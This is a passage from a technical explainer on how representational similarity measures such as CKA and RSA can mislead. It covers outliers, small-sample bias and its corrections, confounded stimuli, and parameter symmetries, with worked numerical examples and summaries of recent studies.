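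To test this on a trained network, they took the activations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images in a convolutional network's last layer before the output. They fitted linear boundaries between the ten classes, then shifted one class in a direction that did not cross any of them. Averaged over the choice of class, CKA between the original and shifted activations quickly dropped to about 0, while a single linear classifier remained more than 90% accurate on both.

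The drop can be smaller. If all the images of a class had the same activations and the ten classes were equally far apart, the theorem would give a limit of 1/3. Shifting a class lowers CKA most when the class was not already well separated from the others.

They also moved single images, averaging the results over ten of them. This could lower CKA too, but they describe the required distance as "relatively high" without giving a number. Their plot extends to shifts of 5,000. Together with the table above, this suggests that one outlier among thousands of ordinary inputs is a less common danger than a shifted group.

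Davari and colleagues made all these shifts by hand, and they acknowledge that many applications may never involve them. But they also found some evidence that networks can produce such shifts. When they trained a network to have high CKA between all its layers, it moved part of one class away from the other images, although the training objective did not specify this.

### When the same inputs dominate both representations

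Outliers can also raise the score. Suppose two representations arrange 10,000 inputs in unrelated ways, each with a participation ratio of 25, and we move the same 100 inputs away from the rest in both. At a distance of 4.5 typical lengths, the shift contributes as much to each Gram matrix's norm as everything else does, and CKA rises from almost zero to about 0.5. At 7.8 typical lengths, it is about 0.9. The score is high because both representations separate the same 1% of inputs from the others, and it depends very little on how they arrange the remaining 99%.

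This appears to cause a well-known pattern in CKA maps, which show the CKA between every pair of layers in a network. In very wide or very deep networks, many later layers have high CKA with one another and form a bright square on the map, called the block structure. Davari and colleagues report that Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith described the pattern in 2021 and traced it in 2022 to a few dominant datapoints with similar characteristics.

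The block is a real property of the activations, since the layers all separate the same inputs, but it does not mean that they represent most inputs in the same way.

Limiting each input's influence can remove the block structure. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) proposes a kernel that records only how similar each input is to its k nearest neighbours. The kernel also scales these similarities so that every input has the same total. An outlier then has no more weight than any other input, however far away it is. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, ordinary CKA produced a block structure, but the new measure did not.

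The measure also stayed fairly high in a version of the two-cube test, because moving a whole cube does not change which points are neighbours within it. The drawback is that the measure ignores how far apart distant groups are. On a benchmark of similarity measures, it had the best average rank for vision models, but CKA did better for language models.

### Why unrelated networks score highly when inputs are few

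Suppose two networks have p neurons each, and all their activations are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Their activations are unrelated, so a useful score would be close to 0.

Each diagonal entry of K is the dot product of an activation pattern with itself, which is a sum of p squares with expected value p. Each off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two unrelated patterns and is 0 on average. When we multiply K and L entry by entry, the off-diagonal products average 0 and the n diagonal products average p² each, so the expected sum is np².

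For K with itself, the off-diagonal entries do not cancel because they are squared, and the expected total is np(p + n + 1). Dividing one expected value by the other gives p/(p + n + 1). Centering removes one dimension from the sample, which changes this slightly:

CKA ≈ p/(p + n)

For 1,000 neurons, two sets of random numbers have a CKA of about 0.91 with 100 inputs but about 0.01 with 100,000 inputs. The score is high with few inputs because random patterns across many neurons are nearly perpendicular to one another. Both Gram matrices therefore resemble a multiple of the identity matrix, and so resemble each other.

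Real neurons are correlated, which reduces the effect. If the activations are Gaussian and both networks have the same eigenvalues, the same calculation gives a score of PR/(PR + n), where PR is the participation ratio and n is the number of inputs. Two networks of a thousand neurons, each with a participation ratio of 25, would score 0.20 with 100 inputs.

The bias also depends on the width of each network, so it can distort a ranking. Murphy and colleagues quote a formula from Smilde and colleagues (2008) for random representations of unequal width:

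CKA ≈ p₁p₂ / √( (p₁² + (n + 1)p₁)(p₂² + (n + 1)p₂) )

Suppose a researcher records 1,000 voxels for 100 images and compares them with three layers with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 neurons. If all the data were random, the scores would be 0.67, 0.91 and 0.95, so the widest layer would appear to match the brain best.

### Debiased CKA

Since the bias comes from the diagonal, the correction removes it. Kornblith and colleagues adopted an estimator of HSIC from earlier statistical work, and Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, set out the steps:

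1. Compute K = XXᵀ and set its diagonal to zero.
2. For every pair of different inputs i and j, replace K_ij with K_ij − rᵢ/(n − 2) − rⱼ/(n − 2) + T/((n − 1)(n − 2)). Here rᵢ is the sum of row i and T is the sum of all entries. Leave the diagonal at zero. Every row of the new matrix K^U then sums to zero.
3. Do the same for L, and compute the cosine similarity between K^U and L^U.

The result is called debiased CKA. It requires more than three inputs and ranges from −1 to 1.

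For Network A and the colour-only network, ordinary CKA is 0.71 and debiased CKA is 0.5. RSA with Pearson's correlation, which also leaves out the diagonal, gave 0.5 as well. For the colour-only and shape-only networks, ordinary CKA is 0 and debiased CKA is −0.5. The debiased score is negative because four random inputs would usually produce some accidental agreement between colour and shape, but these four were chosen to produce none. With so few inputs, removing the bias does not make the estimate precise.

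Murphy and colleagues tested the correction on random matrices with 1,024 rows. One matrix always had 1,024 columns, and the other had between 10 and 250,000. Ordinary CKA increased with the number of columns; the formula above predicts a rise from 0.07 to 0.71. Debiased CKA stayed near zero throughout.

They then compared two vision models, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain recordings from people looking at images. One set of recordings used functional MRI and 720 images. The other used 1,854 images and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. As controls, they shuffled the brain responses so that the responses no longer matched the images, or replaced them with random numbers.

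Ordinary CKA was high even for random data. Shuffling the responses so that they no longer matched the images left it unchanged for MEG and lowered it only slightly for MRI. Debiased CKA was zero for both the random data and the shuffled responses. With the responses in the correct order, it was slightly positive for MRI and still about zero for MEG. Without the shuffled control, ordinary CKA would have made the models appear similar to both kinds of recording.

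The same problem appears with language models. Wang and colleagues compared a language model's activations for 1,024 captions with an image model's activations for the matching pictures. Ordinary CKA increased when they added random noise to the language model's activations or shuffled the pairs. Debiased CKA did not show these false increases.

Noise lowers a CKA score that starts above √(PR/n) and raises one that starts below it, where PR is the participation ratio of the representation without noise. This is why noise raises the score here but lowered the score of two identical representations in the previous section, where CKA approached √(PR/n).

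Debiased CKA also partly protects against a single outlier. If we add a third neuron to Network A that responds only to the red circle, only one entry of K changes, the red circle's dot product with itself. Debiased CKA leaves out that entry, so it stays at exactly 1 as the response grows, while ordinary CKA falls towards 0.47. But if the outlier moves along a direction in which the other inputs also vary, its dot products with them change too, and debiased CKA can fall. Debiasing helps little with a shifted class in a large sample, because the shift changes the dot products between many pairs of different inputs.

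### Recording only some of the neurons

Researchers who study brains usually sample neurons as well as inputs. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA is then too low on average. If Q_a and Q_b are the numbers of recorded neurons and γ_a and γ_b are the participation ratios of the full populations, debiased CKA is approximately the true value multiplied by

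1 / √( (1 + (γ_a − 1)/Q_a)(1 + (γ_b − 1)/Q_b) )

Suppose two brains have identical geometry with a participation ratio of 300, and we record 200 neurons from each. Debiased CKA will be about 0.40 instead of 1, even with unlimited inputs.

The error comes from the denominator of CKA, which compares each representation with itself. This comparison includes the product of each neuron with itself, and these products make up too much of the total when there are few neurons. The numerator compares neurons from two different brains, so it does not have this problem. Chun and colleagues correct the denominator by leaving out these products, much as debiased CKA leaves out the product of each input with itself. Their estimates of HSIC are unbiased, but the resulting CKA still has a small bias because it involves a square root and a division.

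Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists, and that the same is true of the squared Procrustes distance. They therefore study the distance between the two centered Gram matrices instead of the cosine of the angle between them. If the networks have p and q neurons, the simplest estimate of the squared centered kernel distance (CKD) is

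CKD² = ‖HKH/p − HLH/q‖²_F / n²

CKD² expands into three HSIC terms that are added or subtracted, with no division by another estimate. Correcting each term for repeated inputs and neurons therefore gives an unbiased estimate of CKD².

They also bound its variance. With M inputs and N_X and N_Y recorded neurons, let ε = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y. The variance is then less than

C · (CKD² · ε + ε²)

The constant C depends on the largest fourth moment of the tuning curves (the average fourth power of a response's deviation from its mean), so extreme activations weaken the guarantee. The input space's dimension does not affect the rate at which the error shrinks, so the huge number of ways in which natural images vary does not by itself mean that researchers need a huge number of images.

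With 100 inputs and 100 neurons from each system, ε in the bound is 0.03. Using 10,000 inputs with the same neurons only reduces it to about 0.02, while doubling both inputs and neurons to 200 halves it. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend recording roughly as many neurons as inputs. The variance followed the predicted pattern in random networks, trained image classifiers and recordings from two monkeys.

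CKD's main drawback is that it depends on the scale of the activations. The squared distance between Network A and the colour-only network is 0.5, but the squared distance between Network A and a copy with all its activations doubled is 4.5, even though the copy contains the same information and has a CKA of 1 with the original. Xiong and colleagues claim only that CKD's sampling error is easier to analyse, not that CKD is a better measure in general.

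### No correction recovers the feature directions

Each of these remedies addresses a particular problem:

| Remedy | What it corrects | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Debiased CKA | inflated scores when inputs are few | shifted groups; low scores when recorded neurons are few |
| Estimator of Chun and colleagues | bias from few inputs and few neurons | shifted groups; a small bias from the division |
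| CKD | the same two biases, with a bound on the error | shifted groups; dependence on scale |
| Nearest-neighbour kernel of Islam and colleagues | the influence of outliers and shifted groups | little information about distances between groups |

None of these measures shows which direction carries a feature. Networks A and B have the same dot products and the same distances between inputs, so debiased CKA is 1 for the pair and a nearest-neighbour kernel based on Euclidean distance cannot distinguish them. The formula above gives a CKD² of exactly 0.

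Corrections for a small number of neurons are not fully rotation-invariant, because they remove the product of each neuron's tuning curve with itself. The corrected HSIC of Network A with itself is −1.33, and that of Network B with itself is 0.67. The true value cannot be negative, so the correction is unreliable with two neurons and four inputs. The two values differ because the activity is divided differently among the neurons, but this difference does not identify the colour direction, which is (1, 0) in one network and (1, 1)/√2 in the other.

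## When do networks that work differently receive a high score?

Two networks can work differently in at least three ways. They may have learned different features, so that one encodes colour and the other shape. They may behave differently on new inputs, even if they agree on every input in the comparison. Or they may encode the same features but use them differently. Suppose we add an output to each of two copies of Network A, so that the first copy's output depends only on the colour neuron and the second's only on the shape neuron. The hidden layers are identical, so their CKA is 1, but silencing the colour neuron affects only the first copy's output. The clustered MNIST networks differed from ordinary ones in this third way, because their output scores depended on fewer neurons while CKA stayed the same.

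An experiment that demonstrates one of these differences does not necessarily demonstrate the others.

### Early layers of trained and untrained networks

Davari and colleagues compared three versions of one convolutional network. The first learned to classify CIFAR-10 images, the second learned random labels for the same images, which it could only memorize, and the third was untrained. In the early layers, the first network had a fairly high CKA with each of the other two, whether or not the networks started from the same random seed. The comparison used an unbiased estimate of HSIC, so the small-sample bias does not explain the result.

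The filters in the first two layers looked very different across the three networks. This is weak evidence of different features, because rotating AlexNet's filters also makes them unrecognizable and leaves CKA at 1. Linear probes give better evidence. Davari and colleagues trained a probe on each of these layers to classify CIFAR-10 images, and test accuracy depended on which network the layer came from. A rotation cannot cause such a difference, because the Gram matrix determines what a linear decoder can extract. The Gram matrices must therefore differ in ways that matter for classifying the ten classes but contribute little to CKA.

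A likely reason for the high scores is that early layers still resemble the images. Suppose a layer multiplies the pixel values X₀ by a matrix W of independent random weights with mean 0 and variance s². With p neurons, the average of WWᵀ is ps²I, so the average Gram matrix is

X₀(ps²I)X₀ᵀ = ps² · X₀X₀ᵀ

Random weights roughly preserve the geometry of the pixels, although the nonlinearity distorts it. If training also preserves much of that geometry, a trained layer and an untrained one will be similar because both are similar to the input. A researcher can check for this by computing CKA between each layer and the raw pixels.

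This experiment concerns learned features. Only one of the networks learned the correct labels, so they also behave differently on new images. That difference depends on all the layers, so it is not a reason to expect a low score in the first two.

### Two features that vary together

Networks can also receive a high score because of the inputs that the researcher chose. The colour-only and shape-only networks had a CKA of 0 on the original four inputs, in which each colour appeared once with each shape. Here are four others:

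| Input | Colour network | Shape network |
|---|---|---|
| large red circle | +1 | +1 |
| small red circle | +1 | +1 |
| large blue square | −1 | −1 |
| small blue square | −1 | −1 |

When every circle in the stimulus set is red and every square is blue, the colour network and the shape network have the same Gram matrix and the same dissimilarity matrix, so CKA and RSA are both 1. The networks still encode different features, so a red square produces +1 in the colour network and −1 in the shape network.

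Two networks that detect different features can receive a high score even when those features are imperfectly correlated. When each network has a single neuron, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two neurons' activations. Suppose one neuron distinguishes red from blue and the other distinguishes circles from squares. If both colours and both shapes are equally common, and 90% of the inputs are red circles or blue squares, the correlation is 0.8 and the CKA is 0.64.

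Because the two columns of activations are identical, a measure that pairs individual neurons would also give a perfect score, so rotation invariance is not the cause here.

Colour and shape in this example are a simple case of a second-order confound, a term used in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2023). Two features are confounded in this way when inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other, and inputs that are far apart in one are also far apart in the other. The paper's example is one system that encodes how surfaces reflect light and another that encodes overall shape. A glossy balloon and a light bulb are similar in both respects, and a dog differs from a light bulb in both.

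For a high RSA score, it is not enough that both features identify the category. Suppose one network arranges four classes along a line according to what the objects look like. Two other networks ignore the objects and encode the horizontal position of a single pixel that somebody has added to each image:

| Class | Object network | First pixel network | Second pixel network |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
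| dog | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| plane | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| ship | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both pixel networks can identify all four classes. With Euclidean distances and Pearson's correlation, the first has an RSA score of 1 with the object network. The second scores −0.29, because its pixels put cats next to planes and dogs next to ships.

### Networks that classify by a single pixel

Dujmović and colleagues tested the idea in four studies. The first compared two systems, each defined by a formula, on 100 points in a plane that formed two clusters. One system's similarities depended on the distance between points (a Gaussian kernel), and the other's on the angle between them as seen from the origin (a cosine kernel). When the clusters were centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1), they were far apart and lay in different directions from the origin, and the two similarity matrices were highly correlated. When the centres were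 (1, 1) and (8, 8), the clusters were still far apart but lay in the same direction, so the cosine system could barely separate them and the correlation was low.

Neither system had changed between the two datasets. Dujmović and colleagues use the term *mimic effect* for a high score between systems that transform their inputs differently, and *modulation effect* for a score that depends on the choice of inputs.

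In the second study, Dujmović and colleagues trained VGG-16, an image classifier, on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and measured the distances between the ten classes in its last convolutional layer. They then searched for ten pixel locations, one for each class, whose distances from one another had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the distances between classes. They added a pixel to every image at the location for its class and trained new networks on these images. For comparison, they trained other networks with pixel locations whose distances were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the class distances.

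The networks' accuracy on new inputs confirmed that they used different features. The ordinary network performed equally well with and without the added pixel, while the others had perfect accuracy with it and were close to chance without it.

The third and fourth studies replaced the ordinary network with the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing that helps primates recognize objects. The third used recordings from two macaques and 3,200 images in eight categories. This dataset was too small for a network to learn from one pixel, so the researchers added a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels instead. They trained the patch networks from scratch so that these would have no features from earlier training on natural images.

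In the second and third studies, the researchers chose the pixels' locations to match a measured dissimilarity matrix. A real confound is unlikely to match one so closely by accident, so the fourth study used only the hierarchy of six categories: human bodies, human faces, animal bodies, animal faces, natural objects and artificial objects. The researchers placed the pixels for animate categories closer to one another than to those for inanimate ones, and the pixels for faces closer to one another than to those for bodies. They averaged the results over five such arrangements and compared them with random placement. The test used 92 images for which human brain scans were already available.

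| Comparison system | RSA when pixel distances matched | RSA with other placements |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary VGG-16 | near the ceiling, about as high as between two ordinary networks | much lower |
| macaque IT | as high as an ordinary network's score with macaque IT | significantly lower |
| human IT | as high as an ordinary network's score with human IT | significantly lower |

A network that relied only on a patch or a pixel therefore received as high a similarity score with a primate brain as a network that had learned to recognize objects. When the researchers removed the patches from the test images, the patch networks' scores with macaque IT were low.

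Some details of the method made high scores easier to obtain. In the comparison with VGG-16, the researchers used only the five images per class with the most typical activations, which removed much of the variation within classes. For macaques, they averaged over each category, which left 28 distances to correlate, although they report similar results with all 3,200 images. The monkeys and people had also seen the original images, so their inputs were not exactly the same as the networks'.

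### Are real image sets confounded?

Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations do not show whether confounds explain any published RSA score. They still say that researchers probably make the mistake of inferring shared mechanisms from high scores. That claim goes further than their evidence, because they introduced the confounds themselves and trained the networks to depend on them.

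Still, the fourth study makes natural confounds plausible. Photographs of dogs probably resemble those of cats more than those of planes in shape, texture and colour. Any of these features could produce distances that follow the category hierarchy, so a network that used one could match a brain that used another.

This would help resolve a puzzle described in an earlier version of the paper, *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022). RSA scores between convolutional networks and people are high, even though the networks often classify images by texture and people mainly use shape. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper, argues that current image sets probably contain such confounds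 and that researchers will have to alter the images to remove them.

### Do similarity scores predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

Ding and colleagues studied behaviour without planted confounds, in collections of networks that differed only in their random seeds. They measured each network's accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. For each layer, they then correlated the network's distance from the most accurate one with the difference in accuracy, as they had for deleted components. All the activations came from ordinary inputs, so this tested whether differences in representation on familiar data predict differences in behaviour on unfamiliar data.

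The first collection was 100 BERT models, all fine-tuned from the same pretrained model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They performed about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs. HANS, the unfamiliar test, includes pairs in which both sentences use the same words but the second does not follow from the first. For example, "the judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer thanked the judge". On this type of pair, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

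Ding and colleagues tested another 100 BERT models on sentence pairs that involve antonyms or numbers. These models covered every combination of ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds. For vision, they trained 100 ResNet-14 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10C, which contains the same kind of images with 19 types of corruption, such as blur and noise.

The table gives the average rank correlation between distance and difference in accuracy.

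| Test | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| Antonyms | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.204 |
| Numbers | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10C | 0.041 | 0.060 | not computed |

Ding and colleagues could not compute PWCCA for the vision networks because there were fewer inputs than neurons.

On HANS, all three measures gave some indication of differences that did not appear in ordinary accuracy. CKA gave the weakest indication, and its gap from the other two was statistically significant at most layers. As in the component-deletion test, CKA may have missed differences in components of moderate variance.

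All the measures did poorly on the other three tests, so replacing CKA with Procrustes or PWCCA would not have helped much. The correlations for the pairs with numbers were not statistically significant at most layers. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models' accuracy varied less on these tests than on HANS, and that differences in pretraining and fine-tuning may be harder to account for together.

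A low correlation can arise because networks that behave differently receive high similarity scores, or because networks that behave alike have very different activations. Accuracy is also a coarse measure of behaviour, since two networks can make the same number of mistakes on different inputs. The experiment shows only that the distance between two networks on ordinary inputs can be a poor predictor of how differently they will perform on unfamiliar ones.

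### Would better inputs solve the problem?

One reply to these results is that the high scores were correct. CKA and RSA compare the geometry of the activations on the chosen inputs, and in the example with red circles and blue squares the two geometries were identical. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists go further and hold that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations in the same system. On this view, systems with the same geometry represent the inputs in the same way by definition. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the geometry depends on which inputs are chosen, and that a neuroscientist usually wants to know whether a brain region uses reflectance or shape.

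The first version of the reply is correct, and it leads to a practical remedy. If we replace the small red circle with a red square and the large blue square with a blue circle, CKA between the colour and shape networks falls from 1 to 0. Dujmović and colleagues recommend experiments like this, which change one property while controlling the others. They also recommend more varied datasets and "controversial stimuli", images chosen because different models make conflicting predictions about them.

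However, researchers can only separate the features they have thought of. Our new set still has a large red circle and a small blue square. If the red square is also large and the blue circle is also small, size is confounded with colour. The number of inputs also limits how many features can be separated. After centering, a feature's values over n inputs form a vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions, so at most n − 1 features can be exactly uncorrelated. For 92 images, the limit is 91 features, and photographs vary in far more ways than that.

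Drawing many images at random protects against confounds that arise by chance in a small set, but not against those present throughout the population. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* presents a method that treats the inputs as a random sample, so that conclusions apply to the whole population they came from. If texture and shape vary together across natural photographs, the conclusion will generalize to other photographs without revealing which feature either system uses. For the same reason, Dujmović and colleagues doubt that cross-validation can remove a confound that is present throughout a dataset.

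Better inputs do not settle which similarity measure to use. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) argues that different similarity measures within RSA identify different mechanisms as shared between networks and brains, and that nothing determines which of these mechanisms matters for recognizing objects.

### When does a high score guarantee the same function?

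Under some conditions, similar representations must support the same tasks. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, work out these conditions by asking what a limited decoder can extract from each representation. Let V be the set of decoders we allow, such as all linear ones, and let H_V(Y | Z) be the lowest average prediction error (cross-entropy) that any of them achieves when predicting Y from the representation Z. The usable information that Z contains about Y is

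I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z)

where ∅ means predicting without any input. It measures how much Z helps a decoder of this kind. A feature may be present in Z but in a form that no decoder in V can read, in which case its usable information is zero.

Two representations Z₁ and Z₂ are functionally similar for a task Y if neither adds usable information about Y to the other:

I_V(Z₂ → Y | Z₁) = I_V(Z₁ → Y | Z₂) = 0

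Two representations Z₁ and Z₂ are representationally similar if maps in V turn each into the other without loss. Almudévar and Ortega prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity for every task that is a deterministic function of the input. If a decoder h solves the task from Z₂, and ψ maps Z₁ exactly onto Z₂, then applying ψ followed by h solves the task equally well from Z₁. The proof requires this combined decoder to belong to V too.

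If the allowed maps are rotations with a single scale factor, this condition holds for centered representations exactly when linear CKA is 1. A perfect CKA score therefore guarantees functional similarity in this sense. Networks A and B meet the condition, but a decoder that reads colour still needs different weights in each, so a perfect score does not identify the colour direction.

Almudévar and Ortega studied scores below 1 in 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision models. They measured representational similarity as the share of variance in one layer that a map from the other could reproduce, calculated this in both directions, and used the lower value. To measure functional similarity, they trained a *stitcher*, a small layer that feeds one network's activations into the remaining layers of another, and compared the stitched network's accuracy with that of the intact second network.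 As representational similarity approached 1, the probability that the stitched network retained more than 95% of the second network's accuracy also approached 1.

CKA and RSA were good substitutes for this measure of representational similarity. Across layers of fully connected networks, CKA accounted for 93.7% of the variation in the version based on rotation and scaling, and RSA for 91.2%. Almudévar and Ortega describe both scores as empirical proxies, not exact estimates of usable information. They tested only supervised vision models and did not compare different types of architecture or make comparisons with Transformers.

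The proof requires a map with no loss, so it does not cover a score just below 1. Suppose we shrink the responses of Network A's shape neuron from ±1 to ±0.1. The best rotation and scaling between this network and the colour-only network reproduces 99% of the variance, and their CKA is 0.99995. A decoder can still read shape perfectly from Network A but can only guess it from the colour-only network. The high probability that Almudévar and Ortega found therefore applies to the tasks they tested, which the networks had been trained on, and may not hold for a feature with little variance.

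Even a map that is lossless on one distribution of inputs guarantees nothing about inputs outside it. On the red circles and blue squares, the colour-only and shape-only networks support exactly the same tasks, because each colour always occurs with the same shape. This is no longer guaranteed once the inputs include a red square.

The theorem also concerns what a decoder could read from the activations, not how either network uses them. It holds for the two copies of Network A with different outputs, since a new decoder could read colour or shape from either copy. But one copy's output depends only on colour and the other's only on shape. That difference is in the weights after the hidden layer, which CKA and RSA do not compare.

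## When do networks that compute the same function receive a low score?

The weights after a hidden layer can cancel a change in the layer. If we double a neuron's activation and halve its outgoing weights, the next layer receives the same input. CKA and RSA compare only the activations, so their scores can fall even when two networks give the same output for every input.

### Copying a neuron

Suppose we replace Network A's colour neuron with ten identical copies and divide the original neuron's outgoing weights equally among them. The outputs stay the same, and every linear readout of the original activations is still available because a decoder can use one copy and ignore the rest.

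The Gram matrix does change. Each copy contributes the same dot products, so the eigenvalue of the colour pattern rises from 4 to 40, while that of the shape pattern stays at 4. Dividing all the eigenvalues by 4, we get

CKA = (1 · 10 + 1 · 1) / ( √(1² + 1²) · √(10² + 1²) ) = 11 / (√2 · √101) ≈ 0.77

The same score results for any two uncorrelated features with equal variance. With k such features and M copies of one of them, the formula is

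CKA = (M + k − 1) / ( √k · √(M² + k − 1) )

which approaches 1/√k as M grows. With ten features, the limit is about 0.32. With two, it is 0.71, the same as the score between Network A and the colour-only network. A score of 0.71 therefore can't tell us whether the second network has lost shape altogether or has kept it alongside a very large number of colour neurons.

Ten copies of the colour neuron have the same Gram matrix as a single colour neuron with activations √10 times as large. Copying the neuron is therefore equivalent to stretching the activations along one direction. CKA is sensitive to stretching by design, so its rotation invariance does not prevent copying from lowering the score.

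The score falls further if the two networks copy different neurons. The table also compares a network with ten colour neurons and one shape neuron to a network with one colour neuron and ten shape neurons.

| Measure | Network A and the version with ten colour neurons | Ten colour neurons versus ten shape neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| RSA, squared Euclidean distance, Pearson | 0.58 | −0.34 |
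| RSA, squared Euclidean distance, Spearman | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Procrustes cosine | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Soft-matching score | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 |
| Linear regression (R²) | 1 | 1 |

The soft-matching score falls too, even though it pairs individual neurons, because ten colour neurons cannot all be paired with a colour neuron in a network that has only one. CCA and linear regression are unaffected by the copies, but this comes with the insensitivity to scale that made CCA so bad at matching layers.

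The lower CKA score reflects a real difference in geometry, which can matter to a decoder whose weights must stay small. In the earlier ridge regression example, the decoder predicted 0.8 for red inputs. With ten colour neurons, it predicts 0.98. But the lower score is not evidence that the networks compute different things or encode different features.

### Other changes that leave the outputs alone

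Copying is one of several such changes. Theiss, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, study a catalogue of weight changes that preserve a network's function exactly. As Yamins and Nayebi summarize the result, all of them affect the hidden activations through some combination of three operations, which are copying neurons, rescaling them and adding redundant ones. The Gram matrix before centering then has the form

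K = Σⱼ γⱼ fⱼfⱼᵀ + Σₖ ηₖ uₖuₖᵀ

Each fⱼ is the tuning curve of a neuron that the computation needs, and each uₖ is the tuning curve of a redundant one. Copying and rescaling change the positive weights γⱼ. Each added redundant neuron contributes a term to the second sum.

Neurons that don't affect the output can largely determine the score. Suppose we add a third neuron to Network A that responds with +3 to the red circle and the blue square and −3 to the other two inputs, and give it outgoing weights of zero. The network still computes the same function, but its CKA with the original network is only 0.16.

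We can rescale a neuron in any ReLU network by multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α. This multiplies the neuron's activation by α but leaves the network's output unchanged. Separately, networks in superposition, which represent more features than they have neurons, can receive low scores because they arrange the same features differently.

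### When a linear match implies a match between neurons

Yamins and Nayebi describe copying and unequal scaling as task-irrelevant symmetries. They contrast RSA and CKA with linear regression, to which their theorem about privileged axes applies.

They define two kinds of alignment between layers, using the values that enter the nonlinearity. Two layers are *weakly aligned* if an affine map turns one layer's values into the other's without merging any distinct points. They are *strongly aligned* if such a map also matches each neuron in one layer to a neuron in the other, apart from rescaling. Networks A and B are weakly aligned before the ReLU, but the 45-degree rotation that relates them does not align them strongly.

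The *weak–strong equivalence* theorem states that if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, every neuron that the task uses in the first of those layers has an exact counterpart in the other network. A ReLU neuron counts as used if its input is positive for some examples and negative for others, and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight.

The proof relies on the kink in the ReLU. As the input varies, the next layer's activations change slope wherever a used neuron crosses zero. The affine map between the networks cannot remove this change of slope, so both networks must have kinks in the same places, and their used neurons must match.

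If the layer after Network A uses the shape neuron, it distinguishes the blue circle from the blue square. No layer after Network B can do this, because the ReLU maps both inputs to the same activations. In that case, the two networks are not weakly aligned at the next layer, and the theorem does not apply.

The theorem also guarantees a larger match when the task requires more neurons. Let d be the number of neurons in the layer, and let m be the fewest neurons that a network of the same design can use to solve the task to a given accuracy. Then at least a fraction m/d of the neurons must match exactly. If the layer has 100 neurons and the task needs 80, at least 80% of the layer's neurons must match exactly.

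Yamins and Nayebi extend this in two ways. First, if the error of the linear match is small enough at both layers, the neurons that the task requires match as closely as we like. Second, in networks without redundant neurons, a linear match at the last layer implies linear matches at the earlier layers, except for a set of weights with zero volume. In transformers, the neuron-matching result applies to the MLP neurons but not to the coordinates of the residual stream.

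They see support in an experiment by Thobani and colleagues (2025) on versions of AlexNet trained from different random starting points. Linear maps matched the networks well before each nonlinearity, less well after it, and well again at the next layer. This is consistent with the idea that nonlinearities make differently oriented representations harder to match linearly, but the experiment did not test whether the networks meet the theorem's conditions.

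RSA and CKA in their usual form have no such guarantee, because strong alignment matches distinct neurons and does not count their copies. Suppose two networks each have a colour neuron and a shape neuron, but the first has M copies of the colour neuron and the second has M copies of the shape neuron. They are weakly aligned at the hidden layer and have identical outputs, yet their CKA is

2M / (M² + 1)

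which is 0.20 for ten copies and 0.02 for a hundred. RSA need not approach 1 either. The reverse inference is safer, since Yamins and Nayebi show that a nearly perfect linear CKA guarantees a close match after rotation and rescaling, and therefore weak alignment.

### Removing redundant neurons before the comparison

The proposed remedy is to reduce each network to a standard form, or *canonicalize* it, before computing the score. The simpler of two versions works as follows:

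1. Merge identical neurons, and discard those that contribute nothing to the next layer's function.
2. Scale each remaining tuning curve to length 1.
3. Build the matrix R = (1/m) Σⱼ fⱼfⱼᵀ/‖fⱼ‖² from the m neurons that are left, and compute RSA or CKA from R instead of K.

Two networks without redundant neurons are guaranteed to have the same R and a score of 1 if they are weakly aligned at adjacent layers and their neurons meet the theorem's other conditions. The score also approaches 1 as the error of the linear match shrinks. In our example, both networks reduce to one colour neuron and one shape neuron. Network A and the colour-only network still have a CKA of 0.71, so the procedure preserves the difference in their features.

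When every neuron has the same weight, a neuron that barely affects the output counts as much as one that determines it. The second version, called *balancing*, instead weights each neuron by the size of both its activity and its outgoing weights, for example by multiplying the length of its tuning curve by the length of its outgoing weight vector. This product stays the same if one length doubles and the other halves.

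The first version is also not rotation-invariant, because it rescales each neuron separately. Suppose Network A's colour neuron responds with ±2 and its shape neuron with ±1, and we rotate the activations by 45 degrees. Ordinary CKA between the original and rotated activations is 1, but canonicalized CKA is 0.86. Canonicalized CKA still cannot identify a colour neuron, because it is 1 for the original Networks A and B, whose tuning curves all have the same length.

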